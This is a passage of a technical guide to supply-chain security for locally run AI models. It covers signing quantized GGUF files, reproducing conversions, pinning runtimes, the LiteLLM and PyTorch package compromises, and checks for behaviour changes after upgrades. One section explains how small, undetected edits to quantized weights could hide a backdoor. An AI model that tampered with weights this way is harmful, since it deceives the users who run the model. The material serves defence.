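On Hugging Face, an uploader's signature on a commit indirectly covers the weights too. There seems to be no current figure for how many uploaders sign their commits, or how many publish OpenSSF signatures.

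As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM can check a model signature, so users shouldn't assume these tools do so. If the publisher provides a signature, users can check it themselves with OpenSSF's program.

Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that checking signatures on models downloaded to company servers was still mostly manual. A Red Hat add-on can check a model before a server starts, but only where an administrator has turned it on. Kliukovkin has proposed a built-in check for KServe, a widely used program for running models on server clusters. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July.

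### Quantization breaks the chain

A signature from Alibaba on Qwen3.8-27B, like a digest, would not help check Unsloth's 4-bit version. This is the hardest problem with signing for people who run models on laptops.

The simplest solution is for the publisher to make and sign the GGUF files as well, so that the user needs to trust only one organisation. But users want different sizes, so publishers would have to make many files. One converter that Liu and Tsai studied offers 23 versions of a single small model. Publishers can also make mistakes. Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 GGUF files that found faulty official versions with no visible sign of a problem, and a signature on such a file would still be valid.

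Whoever converts a model to GGUF can sign the resulting file along with a provenance record that names the source weights and describes the conversion. A dishonest converter can sign a false record, so the record is useful mainly because it lets others repeat the conversion and compare the results.

| Solution | Whom the user has to trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher makes and signs the GGUF file | The publisher | The publisher made a faulty or malicious file |
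| The converter signs the file and a provenance record | The publisher and the converter | The converter altered the model and signed a false record |
| Other people repeat the conversion | The publisher and at least one honest person who repeated it | The source weights or calibration data were already malicious |

### Can someone else repeat a conversion?

Other people can usually reproduce a conversion if whoever made it pins and publishes more than the conversion program's version. Conversion has two stages, and the first turns the publisher's safetensors files into a full-precision GGUF file. Liu and Tsai repeated this stage for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and got exactly the published file. A newer version of the program produced the same weights but different metadata.

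The second stage, quantization, also requires the precision of each tensor, which a label such as Q4_K_M doesn't determine. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the small model's 23 versions from the label alone, but reproduced all 23 after copying each tensor's precision from the published files. For the 4-bit version of IBM's granite-4.2-3b, they matched 263 of 363 tensors using the label and all 363 using the exact precisions.

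These results are from a standard PC processor. On an Apple chip, two 8-bit files each had one tensor that never matched. Those tensors contained blocks of zeros, which the two processor types stored with different codes for the same numbers. One 4-bit file from an older llama.cpp release didn't match on either machine. That release tailors the quantizing program to the computer that builds it, and Liu and Tsai couldn't work out which computer the converter had used.

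Calibration data causes another difficulty. Many converters first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, and save the results in a file called an *importance matrix*. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text. Their values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.0055%, but this changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. The converter therefore has to publish the importance matrix itself and include its digest in the signed record.

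If the tensors match, the weights are identical. The digests of the whole files can still differ, because the quantizing program writes the importance matrix's location on the converter's computer into the metadata. Anyone who repeats a conversion should compare the tensors first and then check how the metadata differs.

Provenance standards don't yet require all this information. A *bill of materials* lists a product's components, and the CycloneDX standard has a version for models. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, goes further and records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program. Liu and Tsai found that neither requires the importance matrix or a description of the build detailed enough to reproduce it. A bill of materials also doesn't show how a file reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes the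 same gap in Sigstore's log, which records who signed a file but not which hub distributed it.

llama.cpp's developers could help by making the quantizer produce the same output on different processors. A proposed change would do this for the types Liu and Tsai compared, but it was still awaiting approval in September 2026. A separate tool, ggufpacker, already packages the inputs for a conversion and publishes records of exact matches between machines. Ordinary software shows how far this can go, as more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux system Debian are reproducible, after about a decade of work.

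### Why a close match isn't enough

A published file may have been tampered with even if a repeated conversion differs from it only slightly. Liu and Tsai estimate that, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide about two million small random edits among the differences that untampered conversions produce. Random edits may do little damage, so they also tried carefully chosen edits. By slightly changing the numbers for one word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

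Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has changed m of them, and a verifier recomputes k blocks chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one changed block is about 1 − (1 − k/N)^m. If the attacker changed 1,000 blocks, checking 0.3% of the file gives a 95% chance of finding one. To have the same chance, the verifier has to check 26% of the file if ten blocks were changed, and 95% of it if only one was. A backdoor is likely to use small, precise edits, so the verifier might as well repeat the whole conversion.

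Few home users will do that for every download. Liu and Tsai propose that independent volunteers repeat conversions and publish signed results in a public log. Until someone runs such a service, a user who distrusts a converter can download the publisher's original weights and quantize them at home, and then has to trust only those weights. For Qwen3.8-27B, this takes roughly 130 GB of free disk space to hold the original, a full-precision GGUF file and the 4-bit result.

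### Does signing help malicious publishers?

A malicious publisher can sign files too. The Open-OSS account that imitated OpenAI in May 2026 could have put a valid signature on its fake Privacy Filter, and a "Signed" label might have made the page more convincing.

A signature helps users tell whether a model came from Meta or from a fake account only if the page shows the signer's name and they read it. The Kaggle prototype signs every upload automatically, so it would also sign models from a fake account. Kaggle can stop outsiders from signing in Meta's name, but not from choosing a similar name. OpenSSF is therefore too optimistic when it claims that users of the prototype no longer have to guess who a model came from.

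The main reply to this objection is that signing makes publishers accountable, which is convincing for established organisations. Sigstore points out that a rogue employee can't secretly release a model in the company's name, because the signing appears in the public log. Investigators can also search the log for other models signed by the same identity. Accountability means much less for someone who opens an account for one attack and then abandons it.

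A model's signature stays valid even after a hub has deleted the model. For signatures to make bad files easier to revoke, as some supporters hope, someone would have to publish a list of rejected digests or signers, and runtimes would have to check it before loading a model.

The objection is therefore a good argument against labelling files only as "Signed". It is much weaker when the user decides in advance whose signature to accept. If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, a verifier set to accept only OpenAI's signature would have rejected the copy from Open-OSS, whether or not the attacker had signed it.

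## How are the runtime and its dependencies pinned, and what does pinning cost?

Hashing and signing a model's files don't protect the program that loads them. The runtime and its libraries are ordinary software packages, often with new releases every few days, and a malicious release can read whatever the user's account can read. Users can pin these packages much as they pin a model by its commit or digest, but there are many more packages to pin. Pinning software also has a bigger drawback than pinning a model, because people keep finding security flaws in old versions.

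### From a version range to an offline copy

When someone installs a Python runtime such as vLLM, the package installer pip also downloads the runtime's dependencies and their dependencies. Developers often specify a range of acceptable versions for a dependency, such as "version 1.80 or later", and pip normally picks the newest release in that range. Each level of pinning fixes more of these choices before installation.

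| Level | Attack it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | A poisoned release outside the range | A poisoned release inside the range |
| Exact version of one package | A poisoned new release of that package | Someone adds a file to the old release, or poisons a dependency |
| Exact version with a digest | A substituted or added file | Someone poisons a dependency |
| Lock file with digests for all packages | A poisoned new release of any package on the list | The list already contains a bad version; software outside the list changes |
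| Container image by digest | A changed image under an old tag, including changed system libraries | The image already contains a bad version |
| Full offline mirror | Any change or deletion on the public sites | The mirror already contains a bad version |

Pinning an exact version number does not fully determine which file gets installed. A release on PyPI can consist of several files, for instance one for Linux and one for macOS. Until July 2026, someone with a project's stolen credentials could add a file to a release that was years old, and people who had pinned that version might have received it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to a post by its developer Seth Larson that Willison (2026) quotes. Larson knew of no case in which anyone had exploited this. Pinning a file's digest also protects against files added to newer releases.

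A *lock file* lists every package, direct or indirect, with its exact version and digest. Many people record their setup with `pip freeze` instead, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that this command saves only names and versions.

With a full offline mirror, the user keeps a copy of every package and installs without a network connection. Two recipes for building Ollama 0.30 on Gentoo, a Linux system that compiles most of its software from source, show what this involves. One fetches a fixed set of source archives first and then builds without the network (Gentoo, 2026). The other downloads llama.cpp and other code during the build, so the build also depends on what the servers deliver that day (Gentoo, 2026). The offline recipe takes more work because it has to apply Ollama's patches to llama.cpp. Ollama normally applies them after downloading llama.cpp, but skips this step if the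 source is already there.

### A Python example and a container example

For vLLM, the user writes one line, `vllm==VERSION`, in a file called requirements.in, with the chosen version number in place of "VERSION". Two commands then create the lock file and install from it:

```
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in
pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

The first command, from the add-on pip-tools, writes all the dependencies and their digests to requirements.txt. The second installs only files that match those digests, and stops if any package lacks one. Adding `--only-binary :all:` to the second command is safer where it works, because building a package from source may download build tools that the list doesn't cover. For later installations, the user repeats only the second command.

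For Ollama in a container, the user downloads a version, looks up its digest and starts the container by that digest:

```
docker pull ollama/ollama:0.40.17
docker images --digests ollama/ollama
docker run -d -p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434 -v ollama:/root/.ollama ollama/ollama@sha256:DIGEST
```

The digest pins the versions of Ollama and the system libraries in the image. It doesn't cover the host computer's graphics driver or the models, which Docker keeps in a separate storage area.

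### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many models, hosted or local, in one format. Agent programs often install it as a dependency, so people can have it without knowing. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI.

The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects run on their own code. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy without pinning a version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that all the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe the compromised scanner read those credentials and passed them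 to the attackers.

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, bypassing the project's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to a timeline by the security company Integrity360. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have exposed the attack.

The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the part of the package that contained it. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that Python reads every time it starts, so installing that version was enough to trigger the attack, as Willison (2026) pointed out on the day in *24th March 2026*.

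According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers on servers. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or ran either version to replace every credential on the machine, because stolen credentials can still be used after the package is uninstalled.

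The malware was discovered partly by luck, because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash a machine at the company FutureSearch. Trend Micro argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. Integrity360 reports that FutureSearch found the cause at 11:48. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public bug report with junk comments and used a stolen account to close it.

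LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI quarantined the packages and breaks the time down into 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until the quarantine. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their version.

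In those 152 minutes, people and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 over the same period. On that basis, about 46% of installations took the newest version without a pin. The number of affected computers is unknown, because one build system can download the same package many times a day.

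### Which users a pin would have spared

A lock file made before 24 March would have kept the malicious versions out because it listed an older one. Pinning only the packages a user had chosen directly would not always have been enough. If someone had pinned an agent program to an exact version, but that program accepted any recent LiteLLM, a fresh installation during those hours would have fetched a malicious version.

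| Setup on 24 March | Result of a fresh installation during the attack |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM with no version given | Poisoned |
| Agent program pinned, LiteLLM left open | Poisoned |
| LiteLLM pinned to 1.82.6 | Clean |
| Lock file from the week before | Clean |
| Lock file updated to the newest versions during the attack | Poisoned, with a matching digest |
| Installer set to ignore releases less than three days old | Clean |
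| Official LiteLLM Docker image | Clean |

The Docker image was unaffected because its builders pin its dependencies and don't install LiteLLM from PyPI. LiteLLM has since moved to pinned tools and short-lived publishing credentials, and now signs its Docker images. It also published digests for 20 earlier PyPI releases that it had checked against the source code, so users had a safe version to return to.

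### The PyTorch nightly incident of December 2022

An earlier attack, in December 2022, used a different weakness to target PyTorch, which vLLM and many other runtimes depend on. PyTorch publishes experimental *nightly* builds on its own package site, and the Linux builds needed a package called torchtriton from that site. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed the PyPI version instead.

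PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December. The false package collected system details, SSH keys and other files from the user's home folder and sent them out through DNS lookups. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

A lock file with digests would have stopped the substitution, because the attacker's file would not have matched the real file's digest. Pinning only the version number might not have helped, since an attacker can give a fake package any version number. But people who install nightly builds want new code every day, so few of them would have been using an old lock file.

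The Python Developer Tooling Handbook mentions other PyPI compromises. In 2022, an attacker compromised ctx by re-registering an expired domain, and in 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics through the project's automated build.

### How many days to wait

Some installers can ignore recent releases, which gives other people time to find malware in them. PyPI calls this a *dependency cooldown* and uses three days in its examples. In the package manager uv, users set a three-day cooldown by adding `exclude-newer = "P3D"` to the settings. PyPI reported in April 2026 that pip would get a similar setting in version 26.1.

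Little evidence supports a wait of three days in particular. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases in about two and a half hours. The same campaign later reached telnyx, a package for a telephone service, and PyPI quarantined it after 3 hours 42 minutes. A one-day wait would have been enough in both cases. The PyTorch attack lasted about five days, so a three-day wait would have protected only people who installed in the first three days. In 2024, a backdoor in the compression library xz stayed in published releases for about five weeks.

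These cases support waiting at least a day, and a week would have covered three of the four. They can't establish the best waiting period, because they include only attacks that someone discovered. Attacks that nobody noticed could have lasted much longer.

Even if everyone waited to install new releases, researchers who work with PyPI would still scan them for malware. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, based on reports from people it already trusted. The common objection that nobody would be left to find the malware is partly right, since a user's crashed machine exposed the LiteLLM attack. That is a reason to fund scanning, but a weak reason for any one person to install releases on the first day.

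Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends exempting them. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate do this by default, but only if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix.

A serious Ollama flaw shows how that can fail. CVE-2026-7482, or Bleeding Llama, lets anyone who can reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory, which may include API keys and other users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that it likely affected more than 300,000 servers. Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, but NewMaxx (2026) reports that the release notes didn't mention security and that the flaw didn't get a CVE number until 28 April. During those 62 days, an update tool that relied on published advisories would not have treated the update as urgent.

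People who updated routinely after a week were protected by early March, while those who moved their pin only for announced security fixes waited until the end of April or later. Professionals also leave pins in place for a long time. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, an automated request in Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's collection of approved container images, proposes moving Ollama from 0.12.11 to 0.24.0 in one jump.

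A new version doesn't always fix a known flaw. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten flaws in llama.cpp, five of which were still unfixed in a build from 1 June 2026. Users could protect themselves against the unfixed flaws only by limiting who could reach the program and which model files it loaded.

The wait before installing a new release should therefore depend on who can reach the runtime. On a laptop where Ollama accepts connections only from the laptop itself, waiting a week to install ordinary releases does little harm. On a server that other people use, operators should install a fix for a flaw in the network code the day it comes out, even though a very new release carries some risk.

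### Pins inside pins

Pinning a program also pins the software built into it. Each recent Ollama release uses a specific llama.cpp build as its engine and records the build number in a file called LLAMA_CPP_VERSION. For Ollama 0.30.10, the build is b9672. For Ollama 0.40.17, Releasebot's notes on the test version of 10 November 2026 list b12257, and its notes on the final version of 21 November list no newer build.

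A user who pins Ollama can't easily replace only the engine. Ollama adds its own patches to llama.cpp, so its b9672 isn't quite the same program as the official b9672. On Macs with Apple chips, Ollama has a second engine based on Apple's MLX software, and the llama.cpp build number doesn't identify that engine's version.

Other programs lag much further behind. localLLM, a package for the statistics language R, went from build b8766 to b11869 in a single update, which covered about 3,100 changes from between April and October 2026. Its users also have to run a separate command to download the new engine, and a digest of the R package would not cover that download unless the package itself checks it.

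To know what they are running, users need to record the version numbers of both the runtime and the llama.cpp code it includes. For Ollama, the llama.cpp version is in the LLAMA_CPP_VERSION file in the source code for the same release. Security notices about llama.cpp use its own build numbers, so someone who follows only Ollama's version may not realise that a notice applies to them.

### The llama.cpp flaws of November 2026

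On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a critical flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, an optional program that divides a model's work among several computers. The server has no login, so anyone who can reach it can use the flaw to write to memory they shouldn't be able to change. They can then crash the server or possibly run their own code. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under a newer scoring system. Neither Faisal nor ThreatRoundup found any sign of real attacks.

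The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, and the developers had fixed it in b12658 on 24 November. Ollama 0.40.17 uses b12257, which is in that range and 401 builds before the fix. Going by build numbers alone, every up-to-date Ollama installation had a critical vulnerability.

But the flaw matters only on computers that run the RPC server, and Ollama probably doesn't include it. According to the llama.cpp guide, whoever compiles the program has to turn on RPC support. A 2025 change, nbp's *Install rpc-server when GGML_RPC is ON*, makes installing the server depend on the same option. Gentoo's recipes for Ollama 0.30 build support for processors and graphics cards but don't turn on RPC. Ollama's own package list for 0.30.8 doesn't list the RPC server.

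This evidence is all indirect, and it concerns version 0.30 rather than the official 0.40.17 download. Users can check their installation by looking for files with "rpc" in their names in Ollama's program folder and for any program listening on port 50052, the RPC server's usual port. If they find neither, this flaw is no reason to rush an upgrade.

People who do run the RPC server should upgrade and keep it off any network they don't fully control. Faisal reports that this was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks, and NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier one, fixed in b8492. The llama.cpp developers call the RPC code "fragile and insecure".

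A second flaw from the same week, CVE-2026-137057, may matter more to Ollama users because it is in llama-server, the part of llama.cpp that Ollama does run. Anyone who can reach llama-server can use the flaw to hang it and use up its memory. The llama.cpp developers fixed it in b12604 on 21 November, the day of Ollama's final 0.40.17 release. Ollama's build is older than the fix, but it is unclear whether a request sent through Ollama can trigger the flaw, or whether Ollama has patched it separately. An attack would freeze the program rather than steal data, so a home user can reasonably wait for the next Ollama release.

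An older pin would have avoided only one of these two flaws. Ollama 0.30.10's engine, b9672, predates the code behind the RPC flaw, which was added in b11450. The llama-server flaw dates back to b7118, so b9672 has it. Upgrading can therefore introduce new flaws as well as fixes.

### Automatic updates

A pin has no effect if the program replaces itself. In October 2025, Ollama automatically updated to version 0.12.4 on a user's computer with two graphics cards. Models stopped loading, and clients hung without a clear error (tsp, 2025, *Ollama models not loading after update (dual RTX 3060)*). Upgrading to 0.12.5 and installing a newer graphics driver didn't help. After a few hours of searching, the user went back to 0.12.3 and everything worked again. Version 0.12.7 failed on the same machine in November.

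This is one report about one computer, and tsp didn't find the underlying cause. But Ollama had no setting for turning the updates off at the time, and tsp suggested blocking the Ollama app in the Windows firewall. Ollama 0.17.1 added that setting in February 2026.

tsp's solution had a cost that nobody could have known at the time. Version 0.12.3 contains the Bleeding Llama flaw, and the log in the report shows Ollama listening on all of the computer's network addresses. If that machine stayed on the old version, anyone who could reach it over the network could have read Ollama's memory.

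Attackers can also exploit automatic updates. CERT Polska (2026), the Polish computer emergency team, warned on 29 April that Ollama for Windows installed updates without checking who had made them, because the function that should have verified the signature always returned success. A second flaw let a forged update place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. CERT Polska confirmed the problem in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5.

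To exploit this, an attacker must first control the reply to Ollama's update request, for instance by breaking into the update server or changing settings on the victim's computer. That is difficult, but an attacker who broke into the server could reach every Windows user who had left updates on. Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security company Striga, who found the flaws, told Help Net Security that version 0.23.0 still had no fix and advised users to turn off automatic downloads (*Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*). The notes for 0.23.3 list a change to "harden update flows", but it is unclear from them whether this fixes the two flaws.

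Pinning Ollama on Windows or macOS requires turning off automatic downloads, so anyone who does it should set a reminder to check for new versions, perhaps once a month. Someone who is unlikely to act on that reminder is probably better off leaving updates on, at least on a Mac, where Ollama does check the signature. An occasional broken update is annoying, but an old version with a published flaw stays vulnerable until someone replaces it.

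## What should be checked again after an upgrade?

A model can behave differently after an upgrade even if all its digests still match. The weights only produce a score for each possible next token. The runtime prepares the model's input, cuts it if it is too long, picks a token from the scores and turns the output into an answer or a tool call. An upgrade can change any of these steps.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

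Ollama's releases from November 2026 contain several such changes, according to the release notes as reproduced by Releasebot.

| Version | Date | Change | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40.14 | 3 November | The OpenAI-compatible interface no longer overrides a model's own sampling defaults | More or less varied answers |
| 0.40.15 | 6 November | More types of GGUF model can handle several requests at once | Small differences between runs |
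| 0.40.16 | 9 November | One interface no longer shortens long inputs silently by default | Possibly an error where there used to be an answer |
| 0.40.17 | 21 November | Turning off "thinking" selects the model's lowest reasoning level instead of having no effect | Shorter reasoning |

The change in 0.40.14 affects programs that use Ollama through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Before this release, if such a program didn't specify a *temperature*, Ollama used 1.0, whatever the model's publisher recommended. Temperature controls how often the runtime picks less likely tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1.0, a publisher's default of 0.6 would lower the 20% to about 9%. Ollama's own chat interface already used the publisher's value, so the same model could behave differently in two programs on the same computer.

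The change in 0.40.16 concerns the *context length*, the maximum number of tokens the model can work with at once. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama, explains that when a conversation is too long, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error and keeps system messages where it can, so an early instruction can disappear. The new behaviour applies only to Ollama's `/v1/responses` interface, so programs that use other interfaces may still lose messages this way.

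The default context length has also changed, rising from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens in Ollama 0.6.7. Ollama's *Context length* now gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, 32,000 for cards with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 for larger ones. Ollama's FAQ still lists 4,096 and doesn't mention graphics memory. Users should therefore record the value their installation uses, or set it with OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH.

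The text the model reads can change even if the chat template doesn't. For some models, Ollama uses a built-in renderer to format the conversation and a built-in parser to find tool calls in the output. Both are part of the runtime, so comparing template digests can't reveal changes to them. According to FreeBSD's *misc/ollama*, version 0.32.3 fixed a fault of this type, in which Ollama silently dropped tool calls at the end of GLM models' answers. Publishers also revise templates after a release. In *Gemma models break mid-chat*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a Gemma 4 model keeps stopping, and a reply mentions a template update from the week before.

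Finally, a new version may do the same arithmetic in a different order. Computers round after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The difference is normally tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

### The Nemotron 3 Super case

In July 2026, a user found that Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model from NVIDIA, kept stopping in the middle of answers. The user was running a 4-bit version of about 87 GB on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with 128 GB of memory. Ollama sends an answer piece by piece, and *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken* describes the stream ending without the marker that gives the receiving program the reason the answer stopped.

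The user tried a lower temperature, which made the failure rarer but did not remove it. The standard version of the model failed in the same way as the user's own long-context version. A test release of Ollama 0.31.2 didn't fix the problem either. After the user went back to version 0.24.0, all 20 test requests, each involving several tools, finished without an error.

The user blamed Ollama's parser. That fits the temperature result, since a parser that fails on certain unusual outputs would fail less often if the model produced fewer of them. The user also suspected a known llama.cpp problem with the computer's GB10 chip, and Ollama had switched to llama.cpp for GGUF models in version 0.30. It is unclear from the thread which explanation is right.

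Downgrading once also doesn't prove that the new version caused the fault, because reinstalling Ollama restarts the program and reloads the model, either of which might have fixed it. Switching versions repeatedly is a better test. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, another user, who had trouble with a programming tool, downgraded, upgraded and downgraded a second time. The fault disappeared, returned and disappeared again.

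### How much 20 clean runs prove

If each request fails with probability p, the chance that n requests in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, p is 13.9%, so the Nemotron user's test can't rule out that version 0.24.0 still fails on one request in eight. At a failure rate of 13.9%, an agent that makes 50 requests a day would have about seven failures.

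| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if none fail, or 473 if one fails. When none of n runs fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which is 15% for 20 runs.

Whether 20 clean runs are enough to show that the old version works better depends on how often the new version failed. If the new version failed half the time, an old version with the same fault would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 runs. If the new version failed 5% of the time, that chance would be 36%. Readers can't make this comparison for Nemotron because the thread doesn't include a failure rate for the newer versions. If a user runs 20 tests on each version and the old one never fails, the new one must fail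 at least five times before chance is an unlikely explanation.

These calculations assume the runs are independent and resemble real use. Sending one prompt 299 times at temperature 0 is closer to a single test, because the model will mostly give the same answer.

### Why answers vary without an upgrade

Users need to know how much the old version's answers varied between runs before they can attribute a difference to the upgrade. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the runtime always pick the most likely token, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

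Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports a test of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

The cause was the *batch size*, the number of requests the server was handling together. Graphics cards add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can slightly change the result. With routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of these routines.

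On a home computer that handles one request at a time, the same version should normally give the same result each time. The result can change if another program is using the model or if the runtime has stored part of an earlier prompt, because the runtime then processes the text in different pieces. Tests are easier to compare if the user restarts the runtime first and sends one request at a time. A different graphics card or software version may give a different but equally repeatable result.

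Number formats also affect reproducibility. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size at temperature 0. Accuracy varied considerably with BF16, a common 16-bit format, but barely with 32-bit numbers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because an early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

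In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. They ran each prompt 50 times on four models and four types of processor, and varied the number of prompts processed together (the batch size). For the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while about 1% varied by as much as five points. The variation was similar across models and processors and grew with the batch size.

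The large variations were in probabilities between about 10% and 90%. With two candidate tokens, changing the difference between their scores by 0.1 can move a probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% only to 99.1%. A fixed limit on changes in probability would therefore be too strict for uncertain tokens and too loose for near-certain ones. Comparing the scores themselves, or the logarithms of the probabilities, is better.

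### Detecting a change from one token

Comparing probabilities can reveal changes too small to show up in the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to do this for hosted models. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. They repeat this ten times for each of the two models or versions being compared, then calculate

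S = average over all tokens of |a − b|

where a and b are a token's average log probability before and after. To find out whether S is larger than chance would explain, they mix the 20 results, divide them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again. If fewer than 5% of many such divisions give an S at least as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

The team tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 overall, compared with 0.878 for a test with 100 algebra questions. Small LoRA changes were harder to detect, because one LoRA training step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

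The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the software. Local users can do so by checking the files, which customers of a hosted service can't do. If every digest matches but the probabilities have changed, the cause is the runtime, its settings or the hardware.

After an upgrade, however, a test this sensitive will often detect a change, because a new engine may well round differently. Users mainly need to know how large the change is.

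### Perplexity and KL divergence

llama.cpp includes a tool that measures this on a longer text. One of its measures is perplexity. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Lower perplexity is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, the probabilities multiply to 0.1, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.1, or about 2.15.

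After an upgrade, the model might give the same three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. These also multiply to 0.1, so the perplexity is still 2.15, although every prediction has changed. Perplexity can show that a model has become worse, but it can miss changes when gains and losses cancel out.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, avoids this problem by comparing the full set of probabilities at each position. If P(x) is the probability of token x before the upgrade and Q(x) the probability afterwards, then

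KL = sum over all tokens x of P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and otherwise positive. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and now have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

KL = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027

At temperature 0, the runtime would pick the same token in both cases, so the text would not have shown this change.

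llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the documentation for the tool, gives values for Llama 3 8B, an older Meta model. They compare each quantized version with the 16-bit one, averaged over a standard text.

| Version | Mean KL divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0.445 | 71.1% |

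To test an upgrade, the user first runs the tool from the old version of llama.cpp with `--kl-divergence-base`, which saves the model's scores to a file. The user then runs the new version on the same text and model file with `--kl-divergence`, which compares the new scores with the saved ones. The saved file is 37 GiB for Llama 3 with the standard text, so a shorter text is more practical at home.

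The tool also reports the difference in perplexity between two versions of a model, along with the uncertainty of that difference. This is more useful than two separate perplexities because both versions process the same text, so most of the uncertainty cancels. For example, the 8-bit Llama 3 has a perplexity of 6.234 ± 0.038, but its difference of 0.003 from the 16-bit version is known to within 0.001.

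Ollama users can instead compare the log probabilities that Ollama's API returns for a fixed set of prompts before and after the upgrade. This tests the program they run, including its patches to llama.cpp and its handling of the chat template.

### Setting a tolerance

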